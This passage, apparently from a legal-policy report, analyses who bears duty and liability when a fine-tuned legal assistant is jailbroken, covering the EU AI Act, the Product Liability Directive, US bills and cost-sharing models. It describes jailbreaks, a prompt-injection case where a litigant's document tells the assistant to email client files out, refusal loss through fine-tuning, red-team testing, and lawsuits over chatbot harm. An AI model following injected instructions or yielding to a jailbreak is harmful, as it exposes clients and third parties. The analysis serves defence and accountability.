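As an exception, the Act has since 2 December 2026 prohibited companies from selling AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system intended for other purposes if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and generating such material is foreseeable, reproducible and possible without significant technical modification.

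This comes close to a robustness duty, and it applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or others report. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union says this misuse includes getting around the safeguards. It lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection as possible measures, and expects them to match the state of the art.

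The rule probably does not affect B while the assistant produces only text. If B adds a tool that edits photographs for use as exhibits, B becomes the provider of a system that could make prohibited images. B could not blame P's model if simple rewording defeated the safeguards or if B's own fine-tuning had removed them. D breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such material.

### The work that only B and D can do

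For ordinary jailbreaks of an ordinary legal assistant, then, D must get its protection from the contract and from how B builds the product. Much of this work is impossible for P and C, because they do not decide what the assistant connects to or who uses it.

Limiting what the assistant can reach is probably the most dependable safeguard, because it works even when the model refuses nothing. Suppose D has 5,000 client files and the trainee works on six of them. If the assistant searches all the files through one shared account, a jailbreak could expose any of them. If the search software checks the trainee's permissions before fetching a document, the same jailbreak could expose only those six. B has to build that check, and D has to keep the permissions up to date.

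The same reasoning applies to actions. A document from the other side in a lawsuit might contain hidden instructions to email the file to an outside address. The assistant cannot follow them if it has no way to send email. If D's lawyers want it to send email, B can require a lawyer to see the recipient and attachments and approve each message before it is sent.

B also writes the system prompt. The prompt should describe the assistant's purpose and the help the assistant must not give, but contain no passwords or client names, since a user may get the model to repeat it. B should keep every version and test the assistant again after each change. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from the Singapore government's technology agency, cites two studies in which small changes to a system prompt or its length weakened a model's safety.

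B should also add filters suited to the product. Goh and colleagues give the example of a shop's refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A sympathetic answer might pass a general safety classifier even though the shop did not want its chatbot to handle the subject at all. B needs a filter that can distinguish a lawyer asking how banks detect money laundering from one asking how to word a transfer so that the bank will not notice. For doubtful requests, the assistant could ask for a client file number before it answers, which would take an honest lawyer only a few seconds and leave a record of any dishonest request.

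D has to give every lawyer a separate account, protect it against theft, and close it when the lawyer leaves. B can then identify users in its requests by codes, which C can block but only D can connect to a person.

Besides questions and answers, logs should record which documents the assistant retrieved, which tools it used, which version of the system prompt was in force, and what the filters did. B needs this information to explain a failure. C may see the text that reaches the model but not how B's software chose it. Since the logs may contain privileged material, D could store them itself and let B see them only during an investigation. Article 26's six-month retention period for high-risk systems is a reasonable starting point for other systems too.

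Outside the high-risk class, D has no general duty under the Act to tell B about a jailbreak, so the contract has to create one. A useful report includes the wording that worked, the time, and the version of the assistant. Before passing the report on, B should repeat the attack on the model alone. If it still works, B should tell P or the fine-tuning service. If it works only in the finished assistant, B probably has to fix the fault.

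### How an application changes the risk

Most legal assistants look up documents before they answer. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, adds passages from a collection of documents to the user's question, so that the model can base its answer on them. Goh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which An and colleagues found that adding retrieval can make language models less safe. B or D therefore can't assume that choosing the documents makes the model safer.

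They do not give the size of the effect, so B cannot use the finding to predict what will happen to its own assistant, but it is still a good reason not to rely on tests of the model alone. Once retrieval is on, the model receives much longer inputs, and strangers may have written some of the text. A score from the fine-tuning service would not reflect either change.

Goh and colleagues propose testing the finished application as a black box, which means that testers send it messages and judge the answers without looking at the parts inside. The method has four steps:

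1. List the harms that matter for this product, and leave out the rest. A chatbot that teaches biology, for instance, does not need tests for unwanted medical advice.
2. Write requests that aim at one harm each, in the language and circumstances of real users, and add disguised versions.
3. Send them automatically through a single connection to the whole application, with its system prompt, retrieval and filters running.
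4. Score the answers with software, check the scoring against human judgements, and calculate the share of safe answers.

The agency tried this on two chatbots that it was about to release to the public. It wrote 1,600 basic requests and put them into attack templates to produce 33,600 harder ones. The two chatbots responded quite differently because their configurations and contexts differed. A language model acting as judge was the most effective way to recognise refusals from both. The tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release.

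The account of this trial includes no safety scores, so it shows that the method is practical but not how much safer the chatbots became. Goh and colleagues also report that the people responsible for the chatbots grew more confident in them. This is weak evidence of safety, because a test that missed the worst attacks would have had the same effect.

Such a score can also mislead. Suppose B's assistant answers 99% of the 33,600 harder requests safely, leaving 336 failures. These could come from 16 basic requests that fail under all 21 templates, or from 336 basic requests that each fail under one. In the second case, a user who tried every template could get a harmful answer to 21% of the basic requests. B should therefore report both the overall score and how many basic requests fail at least once.

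A black-box test does not show which part of the assistant caused a failure. B can find out by sending the same requests to several configurations, using a collection of invented documents in place of client files. With 500 requests, the results might look like this hypothetical example:

| Configuration | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Tuned model alone | 30 |
| With the system prompt | 22 |
| With the system prompt and document retrieval | 41 |
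| Complete assistant, with filters | 9 |

Here the complete assistant looks much better than the tuned model, but retrieval has nearly doubled the failures the filters must catch. If B loosened the filters to stop them blocking criminal judgments, up to 41 harmful answers could reach users. B would do better to fix retrieval first, perhaps by clearly marking retrieved text as evidence rather than instructions, and then rerun all four tests.

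Goh and colleagues designed the method for simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user, a description that fits D's trainee fairly well. The method does not cover a patient attacker who builds up a request over many messages, which they leave to future work. They add that a poor score doesn't have to rule out release if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely.

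### Whether small builders can manage this

B may have five engineers, none of whom has ever attacked a language model, and P's Article 53 documentation does not have to cover the jailbreaks that already work on the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. They also doubt that disclosure duties can solve the problem of responsibility spread across many parties. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that testing applications may shift the burden away from the companies that develop the most advanced models, and insist that such tests should complement those companies' own evaluations rather than replace them.

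The builder and the deployer know things that the provider cannot find out by testing its model more thoroughly. The provider does not know that the assistant can open client files, that half its users practise criminal law, or that a question about offshore trusts is routine in one department and strange in another. If the provider set the limits for every product built on its model, it would have to block legitimate legal questions or allow requests that a refund chatbot should never answer.

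The objection is strongest for tasks that need expertise in attacking models, and much weaker for tasks that need knowledge of the product. A lawyer at B can list what the assistant must refuse to help with and write 200 realistic requests. An ordinary software engineer can restrict the assistant's access to files. Neither should have to invent new jailbreaks or train a classifier from scratch. P or C can supply attack templates, a scoring tool and adjustable filters, which B can combine with its own requests. D may have no engineers, but it can still manage accounts and permissions and report problems.

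Singapore's technology agency is dividing the work in much this way among its own teams. It is developing shared platforms for safety tests (Litmus) and guardrails (Sentinel) so that each team does not have to build its own. Independent companies have no central agency to do this. C is probably best placed to offer something similar, since it already runs filters for many builders and could spread the cost across them.

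## Who pays when a safeguard fails

Suppose the trainee at D jailbreaks the legal assistant and uses it to write months of threats to a witness in one of the firm's cases. The witness becomes seriously ill and can no longer work. D loses the client and spends €500,000 dealing with the incident. The witness has no contract with any of the companies, so liability law determines who owes the witness compensation. Who bears D's losses depends mostly on its contract with B.

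### What contracts settle between the companies

P's usage policy bans threats, and P requires C to pass the ban on to its customers. C puts it in its terms with B, and B puts it in its terms with D. Each company promises that those further down the chain will follow the ban, so the trainee's threats can put both D and B in breach of contract, even if neither knew about them. But the policy doesn't commit P to making the model refuse, so if B wants a promise about how well the safeguards work, it has to negotiate one separately.

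An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's costs if an outsider sues it. Large model providers' indemnities for business customers have mostly covered copyright claims over a model's output, so they probably wouldn't cover the witness's claim. Indemnities in the other direction can be broader. B may have to cover P's or C's costs whenever somebody sues them over how people used B's product.

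A customer that fine-tunes a model can lose its protection against claims caused by failed safeguards. Suppose the model provider agrees to cover such claims, with an exception for modified models. If the exception applies to any claim involving a modified model, the customer loses its protection as soon as it fine-tunes, even against jailbreaks that also work on the original model. If it applies only to the extent that the modification caused the claim, the customer is still covered for weaknesses in the original model.

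The second wording is fairer, but B needs evidence to benefit from it. If the trainee's jailbreak also works on P's original model, B can argue that its tuning did not create the weakness. B should test this soon after an incident, before P retires the original. The result may still be unclear. If the jailbreak works in one of ten tries on the original and nine of ten on the tuned copy, both companies contributed to the failure, and the contract should specify how they share the cost.

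A liability cap limits what one company can recover from another. Software contracts often set the cap at the fees paid over the previous year. If D pays B €40,000 a year, such a cap would leave D with at least €460,000 of its €500,000 loss, even if B's carelessness caused all of it. JPMorgan goes further and leaves the customer to bear losses from an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

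D could ask for a separate, higher cap for failed safeguards. It should also ask to see B's insurance, because a company with five engineers probably can't pay €5 million from its own funds.

Rights to suspend limit the harm but can create new losses. If C suspends B over the threats, B may owe refunds to its other clients while C owes B nothing. B can reduce this risk by getting C to agree to block only the user responsible when that is enough.

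### What the EU's new liability rules cover

None of these contracts can limit what the companies owe the witness under the EU's revised product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but this was corrected in May 2026.

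If B first sold its assistant in October 2026, the old rules apply to that version. But a product counts as new once it is substantially modified, including by a software update, so later fine-tuning could bring the assistant under the new Directive.

Software is a product under the Directive whether customers install it or use it through a cloud. Information is not a product, so nobody is liable under these rules for the content of an e-book. P might argue that a threatening letter written by its model is also information. That argument seems weak, because the alleged defect is in the software that wrote the letter, but courts will have to decide what counts as information.

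Only people can claim compensation, and only for certain losses.

| Loss after a jailbreak | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The witness's medically recognised psychological illness, including treatment and lost income | Yes |
| The witness's pain and suffering | If national law allows compensation for it |
| A private person's deleted photographs | Yes, for any cost of restoring them |
| D's deleted client files | No, because D uses them professionally |
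| Money that a client loses to fraud, with no other damage | No |
| Confidential letters that the assistant reveals | No, although data protection law may give a separate claim |
| D's investigation costs and lost client | No |

Most jailbreaks that a law firm would worry about, such as those that help someone commit fraud or get at client files, cause losses the Directive does not cover. The Directive matters much more to a company that sells a medical assistant or a companion chatbot, where a failed safeguard is more likely to injure someone. People who lose only money still have to rely on a contract or on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault.

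### Which companies the witness can sue

B is the manufacturer of the assistant because it developed the product and sells it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components it built in, including P's model. Branding has a clearer effect here than under the AI Act. If D offered the assistant to clients under its own name, as "D Legal Help", D would count as a manufacturer too.

P is probably the manufacturer of a component. If B uses the model through an API, the model may be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product cannot perform one of its functions, and the Directive treats related services as components. P is liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective.

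C can be liable in several ways, although the AI Act gives it hardly any duties as a reseller. If P is in California and C brings P's model onto the EU market, C may be the importer, which is liable alongside P. If C is only a distributor and the witness cannot identify a liable company in the EU, the witness can ask C to name one. C is then liable unless it names such a company, or its own supplier, within one month of the request. The representative that P must appoint in the EU under the AI Act may also be liable, so anyone who takes on that role should ask P for an indemnity.

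C's classifier could also be a defective component. When a product exists to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm, and a classifier that misses months of threats seems comparable.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If B built its assistant on a model published by volunteers, B could be liable for the model's defects but the volunteers could not. The exemption is less certain to cover a company that publishes weights for free to attract paying customers.

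D is normally just a user under these rules. The witness might still have a claim against D under national law, because D supervised the trainee badly or because it employed the trainee.

### Whether a jailbroken model is defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The second part of the test depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not on what any individual expects. Because no model resists every attack, the public can hardly be entitled to expect one that does. A single successful jailbreak should therefore not be enough to prove a defect.

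P and B could also argue that the trainee misused the product. The Directive takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The examples in the recitals are children and people who lose concentration while operating a machine. An adult who spends an evening defeating safeguards to threaten someone is very different from either.

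The witness has a good reply, however, because the recitals also discuss attackers. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and under Article 13 a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. On this view, the trainee exploited a weakness and the witness is an innocent outsider. This seems the better view of a jailbreak that harms someone other than the user. Even so, the vulnerability must make the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

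The result will probably depend on how easily the safeguards failed. The witness would have a strong case if the trainee copied a jailbreak that had been on a public website for six months, or if B's tuned copy complied with plain requests that P's original refused. The case would be weak if a skilled attacker needed weeks to find a new technique and B blocked it the next day. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 4.5% per attempt, so P could defend its safeguards much more easily than B could.

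Courts also consider how a company presents its product, so B raises the standard it has to meet if it advertises its assistant as "jailbreak-proof". A warning that users may get past the safeguards does not make a defective product safe. B's product is not defective merely because a competitor's is more resistant.

Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what B itself knew. This defence would probably fail for refusals lost through fine-tuning, since researchers have reported that effect since 2023. It is more plausible for a new jailbreak, but it weakens once the jailbreak becomes known. New knowledge counts for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to update it, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The Directive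 does not directly require updates, but this liability gives B a strong reason to fix known jailbreaks quickly. P can't update weights that customers have downloaded, so its control over those copies may end much sooner.

The witness has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but cannot inspect the model. If the claim is plausible, a court can order B and P to disclose relevant evidence, including summaries prepared for the case. If they refuse, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the witness shows that it is likely and technical reasons make it excessively difficult to prove. The companies can rebut these presumptions.

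The test records discussed earlier could therefore decide the case. A good comparison of the original and tuned models would help B rebut a presumption, while a record of a failure that B ignored would help the witness. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. If an engineer emails B's in-house lawyer to ask whether B can launch despite a poor score, that email may end up in court.

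### Whether B's fine-tuning is a substantial modification

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. B is already liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, so this rule matters mainly for P. If B has turned P's model into a new product, P can argue that it did not manufacture the defective version.

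The Directive takes its definition of a substantial modification from product safety rules where those contain one. The AI Act's definition covers high-risk systems, which B's assistant probably is not. The one-third rule comes from non-binding guidelines on a different question, so a court would probably not treat it as the threshold here either. Without a threshold in those rules, a change is substantial only if all of the following are true:

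- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type.
- The manufacturer did not foresee that change in its initial risk assessment.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

B's fine-tuning changes the model's performance, and it increases the risk if refusals weaken. But if P sells a fine-tuning service, it almost certainly foresaw that customers would tune its model on specialist documents. On this reading, B's tuning is probably not a substantial modification. The recitals are looser and suggest that a changed risk profile could be enough by itself, but they cannot override the article. The test does not depend on compute, so tuning on ten harmful examples could be a substantial modification if it removed the refusals in a way that P had not foreseen.

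P's control over the tuning leads to a similar result. A manufacturer's control includes changes that other companies make with its authorisation or consent. P authorises the tuning if B uses P's service, and probably also if P lets C offer tuning. P then cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect appeared after it released the original model, so it could be liable for a copy on C's servers that it has never been able to test.

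P has another defence, because a component manufacturer is not liable if the product's defect results from the product's design or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. B's 10,000 documents and its order for a tuning job look a lot like instructions. B could reply that P's service set the learning rate, left out safety examples or approved the copy after testing it. The more of these steps P's service handles, the harder it will be for P to blame B's instructions.

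The answer may be different for downloaded weights. If a customer strips out the refusals in breach of P's licence and sells the result, P did not consent, and the customer probably becomes the manufacturer. If the licence allows any kind of fine-tuning, a court could find that P consented. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a component being added just by making it technically possible to add one. P could argue that the same applies to fine-tuning.

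### Dividing a €300,000 award

Suppose a court finds that both P's model and B's assistant were defective and awards the witness €300,000. B and P are jointly and severally liable, so the witness can collect the whole amount from either, and chooses B.

B can then seek a contribution from P. The Directive allows this but leaves the shares to national law. If the two companies are equally at fault and national law divides the cost accordingly, P's share is €150,000. But P's contract caps its liability to B at €50,000. If the cap covers this type of claim, then:

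B's final cost = award − the smaller of P's share and P's cap
= €300,000 − €50,000 = €250,000

Without the cap, B would have paid €150,000. The cap affects how the companies divide the cost, as does the witness's choice of which company to sue. The cap does not reduce what the witness receives, because Article 15 forbids contracts from limiting liability to the injured person.

| Who pays the witness first | Terms between P and B | P's final cost | B's final cost |
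|---|---|---|---|
| B | No cap | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| B | P's liability to B capped at €50,000 | €50,000 | €250,000 |
| P | The same cap | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| P | The same cap, but B is bankrupt and uninsured | €300,000 | €0 |
| P | B must reimburse P for all claims over its product | €0 | €300,000 |

The cap makes no difference in the third row because it limits what P owes B, and here B owes P. The witness's choice of defendant can therefore move €100,000 from one company to the other, although neither has done anything differently. As the fourth row shows, P has a good reason to check that B has insurance, because P's contract with B will not protect P from the witness if B becomes insolvent.

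P's cap is probably valid if national law allows it, because the Directive leaves recourse to national law and bans caps only against the injured person. However, Article 12 lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component agree not to seek recourse from that company. One could infer that large suppliers, presumably including P, may not restrict recourse at all. B could also challenge the cap under national rules on unfair contract terms. B might use the Article 12 rule itself if a legal publisher built B's assistant into a larger product.

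If B buys P's model through C and has no contract with P, a liability cap in C's terms may not protect P. B should check whether C's terms bind B to P's limits before assuming that it can recover only €50,000.

B can recover from P only if P is also liable to the witness. If the original model was safe enough and B's tuning alone caused the defect, B pays the full €300,000 and the cap is irrelevant. B could also sue the trainee, who probably does not have €300,000.

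Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole burden on one company makes it answer for things it neither knows about nor controls. Joint liability does this deliberately so that the witness doesn't have to work out which company weakened which safeguard. Recourse should then shift the cost to the company that caused the problem. A low cap prevents this and gives P less reason to fix a weakness that B cannot repair.

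### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Another twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

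Delay in putting a directive into national law matters because the directive generally does not bind private companies until then. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant in Vienna may for a while have a harder case than one in Munich.

National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the Directive. Finland will not allow manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption. Denmark plans to keep its own rules for distributors, under which C would have to prove that it did not make the product dangerous. The Directive generally forbids stricter or looser national rules, so courts may have to decide whether the Danish, Finnish and Swedish versions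 are valid.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to get evidence about an AI system and to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. This could have helped people whose losses the product rules don't cover, such as a client who loses money to a fraud that the assistant helped to plan. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

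In an October 2026 debate, members of the European Parliament disagreed about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Greens also want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already has a full set of rules. That is a weak answer for someone who has lost money, because the Act's fines do not compensate victims. Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) interviewed Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, about the gaps the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain. For now, victims of purely financial harm depend on national law.

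### American lawsuits

A US lawsuit tested whether a supplier further up the chain can be liable. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed that claim to continue, along with product liability claims against Character Technologies. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google had to pay. The case shows that a supplier like P can face more than a year of litigation over another company's product, but it is weak evidence that P would lose, partly because the claims concerned the design of a companion chatbot that children used and did not depend on a jailbreak.

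Raine v. OpenAI more directly concerns jailbreaks. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that their son got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying he was writing a story, and that ChatGPT itself gave him the idea. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Under the EU's new rules, the strength of that argument would depend on who was hurt. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, so a company could argue that it owed less to a user who carried out a jailbreak, but it could not use the trainee's jailbreak to pay the witness less. The argument would be weaker against a child, because courts consider children's foreseeable behaviour when deciding whether a product was defective.

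## Choosing between ways of dividing the duty

Liability law determines who pays after a failure. Legislators and companies can also decide in advance who must keep the safeguards working, and they have tried or proposed at least five rules for assigning that duty.

| Rule | Who answers for B's tuned copy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer rule | P, unless B's tuning is very large | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 |
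| Threshold rule | B, but only if its tuning exceeds a compute threshold | The EU's guidelines |
| Product rule | B, as the company that offers the assistant to the public | China's 2023 measures on generative AI |
| Tuning rule | Whoever runs the training job: P, C or B | No law, but some fine-tuning services partly work this way |
| Safeguard rule | One named company for each safeguard | CoSAI's 2026 framework |

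### Where the rules come from

California came close to adopting the developer rule. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. According to the law firm Foley (2024), a copy fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 FLOP counted as a "derivative" of the original. The bill would have barred the developer from offering the model or a derivative commercially or publicly if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

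An analysis for the California Assembly gives the fine-tuning threshold in compute alone, as 3×10^25 FLOP. The version the National Law Review describes also required the tuning to cost more than $10 million. B would have to use over 800,000 times as much compute as it does to reach the compute threshold, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for B's copy under either version.

For the smallest models that SB 1047 covered, its threshold nearly matches the EU's, since a third of 10^26 is 3.3×10^25. The rules differ more on smaller changes. SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for them, while the EU's guidelines do not settle who is responsible. But the bill dealt only with catastrophic harm, and it would not have covered P's model, which is too small at 5×10^25 FLOP. According to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the state's attorney general could seek a fine only if a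 developer had failed to take reasonable care and a critical harm had followed. Otherwise, the attorney general could only ask a court for an order against the developer.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, follow the product rule. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China is responsible for the content as its producer. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model (such as by further training) and report to the authorities. Providing access through an API also counts as offering a service, so P or C could be covered. The measures exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. B would clearly have the duty if it sold the assistant to ordinary people, but this is less clear if it sells only to law firms.

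Chinese technical guidance from 2024 also sets numerical thresholds. A service should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A regulator can check this much more easily than the EU's "sufficiently robust" requirement, though passing is only weak evidence that a service can resist skilled attackers.

The product rule also resembles what some courts already do. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot, which nobody had jailbroken, misdescribed the airline's bereavement policy.

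No law yet makes the company that runs a fine-tuning job responsible for the result. OpenAI and Microsoft voluntarily test tuned models before release and block some of them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests that a law could require original developers to watch for tuning that compromises safeguards and to cut off customers who do it. The tuning rule would also apply to C when C runs the job, and to B when B tunes downloaded weights.

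CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's built-in safety systems, the application developer for the application's safety systems, and the customer organisation for managing access. Its division of content filtering fits less well. It makes the model provider accountable and the customer organisation "responsible", although D usually can't change the filters and, on Bedrock, AWS runs them. It also departs from its principle of one accountable party by listing retrieved documents on a managed platform as "shared". It sets no penalties and leaves the consequences of a failure to law and contracts.

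The companies that write such a framework have an interest in how it divides the work. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced CoSAI as an industry forum. Adkins and Venables were security executives at Google, which develops models and resells other companies' models.

### What California and New York enacted

A year after the veto, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 FLOP, but a company becomes a developer under SB 53 only if it uses, or intends to use, that much compute itself. B is far below that threshold, so it is not a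 developer under the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Neither law requires C, B or D to preserve a model's refusals, and neither clearly makes P responsible for copies that other companies have tuned. If B's assistant loses its refusals, a client in California or New York has to rely on B's contract and on general liability law.

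### Five tests for a rule

A good rule puts the duty on a company that can prevent the failure, has the information to do so, can pay if it fails, and is easy for a regulator to find. The rule should also do little to weaken competition or discourage the release of model weights.

| Rule | Can the company prevent the failure? | Does it have the information? | Can it pay? | Can a regulator find it? | Competition and open weights |
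|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes for the original; for tuned copies, mainly if it runs the service | Knows the model, but may not see the tuning | Usually | Yes | Gives P a reason to restrict tuning and keep weights private |
| Threshold | P can for small changes only if it controls the tuning; a large modifier usually can | A large modifier knows its own changes, but not all of the original's weaknesses | Usually | Yes, if large modifiers report themselves | Light burden on small builders |
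| Product | Can add filters and limit access; cannot repair P's model | Knows its users, but not the model's known weaknesses | Often not | Yes, if services have to register | Heavy for small builders; light for companies that only publish weights |
| Tuning | Yes on a hosted service | Sees the data and the tuned copy | P and C can; B may not | Hosted services yes; private tuning rarely | Makes hosted tuning dearer, so some customers may download weights instead |
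| Safeguard | Yes, where the assignment matches control | Usually, with the same condition | Varies | Only if a law adopts the assignments | Little direct effect; paperwork for small builders |

A regulator would have to watch far more companies under some divisions of the duty than under others. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of earlier ones. A regulator could inspect the main fine-tuning services every year, but not every builder, and it would often not know that somebody had tuned a model on a private machine.

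The developer rule does well on payment and enforcement but could harm competition. If P answers for every copy, its safest response is to forbid outsiders from tuning the model and sell its own legal assistant. It would also have a reason to store customers' conversations for longer. A rule that binds only the original developer also creates a loophole, because P could set up a subsidiary to do the tuning that P may not do.

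The product rule has the opposite problem. A company with five engineers might have to answer for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests two American schemes for paying victims when it is hard to divide the blame: the insurance pool that nuclear operators share, and the tax on each vaccine dose that funds compensation for injuries. A small charge on every fine-tuning job could fund a similar scheme, which would pay the witness even if B went bankrupt. But the charge would give B no reason to test its copy unless customers that tested paid less.

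### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The duty could go to whichever company can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea, the cheapest-avoider principle, in a 1970 book on accident law. Barrett and colleagues' rule, based on information and capability, is similar but doesn't compare costs.

Suppose weakened refusals in B's assistant would cause an expected €100,000 of harm a year. The fine-tuning service could run a standard test for €2,000 and prevent half of it. B could spend €3,000 writing realistic legal requests, but without the service's tools this would prevent only a fifth. If the service added B's requests to its standard test, 90% of the harm would be prevented.

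| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| The service | €2,000 | €50,000 | €52,000 |
| B | €3,000 | €80,000 | €83,000 |
| Both | €5,000 | €10,000 | €15,000 |

If only one company can have the duty, the service should have it under this principle. But the cheapest result requires both companies to act. The service could still achieve it by requiring B to supply the requests as a condition of tuning, or by paying B for them. That works if the two can easily reach an agreement and each can easily check that the other keeps it, which is harder for a service with thousands of customers.

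The principle also gives a useless answer when the cheapest avoider wants to cause the harm. A malicious customer, for example, could prevent the harm at no cost by not fine-tuning the model. The duty therefore has to go to the cheapest avoider that will respond to it, which is usually the fine-tuning service.

A third difficulty is that costs depend on who has had the duty so far. Testing tuned copies may look expensive for C only because nobody has required C to build the tools. P can also prevent all the harm from tuning at very little cost by forbidding it, but D then loses a useful assistant, and a fair comparison has to count that loss.

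Hilbert would divide responsibility according to what each company intended and could foresee. Hilbert argues that if someone downstream strips a model's safeguards, the developer's share should fall and the share of the company or person using the model should rise. This makes sense when a person tunes downloaded weights in secret, but it is less convincing when P runs the tuning job, since P could have refused it. It also does not settle B's case, because B chose the documents but never intended to weaken anything.

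Hilbert's proposal on proof would be more useful here. Under American cleanup law for polluted sites, as Hilbert describes it, each company that contributed is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. If legislators applied this to language models, P, C and B would each have a strong reason to keep test results, because without them a company could not show that it had left the model's refusals intact.

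### When a weak rule makes a model less safe

A rule can also change how much the other companies invest in safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a mathematical model of a regulator, a company that develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it. The last two correspond to P and B. In the simplest version, they act in this order:

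1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for P, for B or for both.
2. P and B agree how to divide the revenue. P gets a share δ, and B gets the rest.
3. P raises the model's safety from zero to x, which costs x².
4. B raises it further to y, which costs (y − x)².
5. Customers pay an amount equal to y, so a safer product earns more.

Either company can walk away if it would lose money, and then neither earns anything. Their profits are:

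P's profit = δy − x²
B's profit = (1 − δ)y − (y − x)²

Suppose the two companies divide the revenue equally, so δ is ½. Without any rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each therefore adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires B to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of P. The product is already safer than that, but P now knows that B has to reach 0.49 whatever P does. If P spends nothing on safety, B pays for all of it and earns 0.245 − 0.49² ≈ 0.005, which is still slightly better than walking away. P's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

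The fall can be larger. If P spends nothing, it earns half of B's required minimum, which is more than 0.1875 once the minimum is above 0.375. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to B therefore makes the product less safe than having no rule. The next table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Minimum safety level | P's contribution | Final safety | P's profit | B's profit |
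|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for B | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
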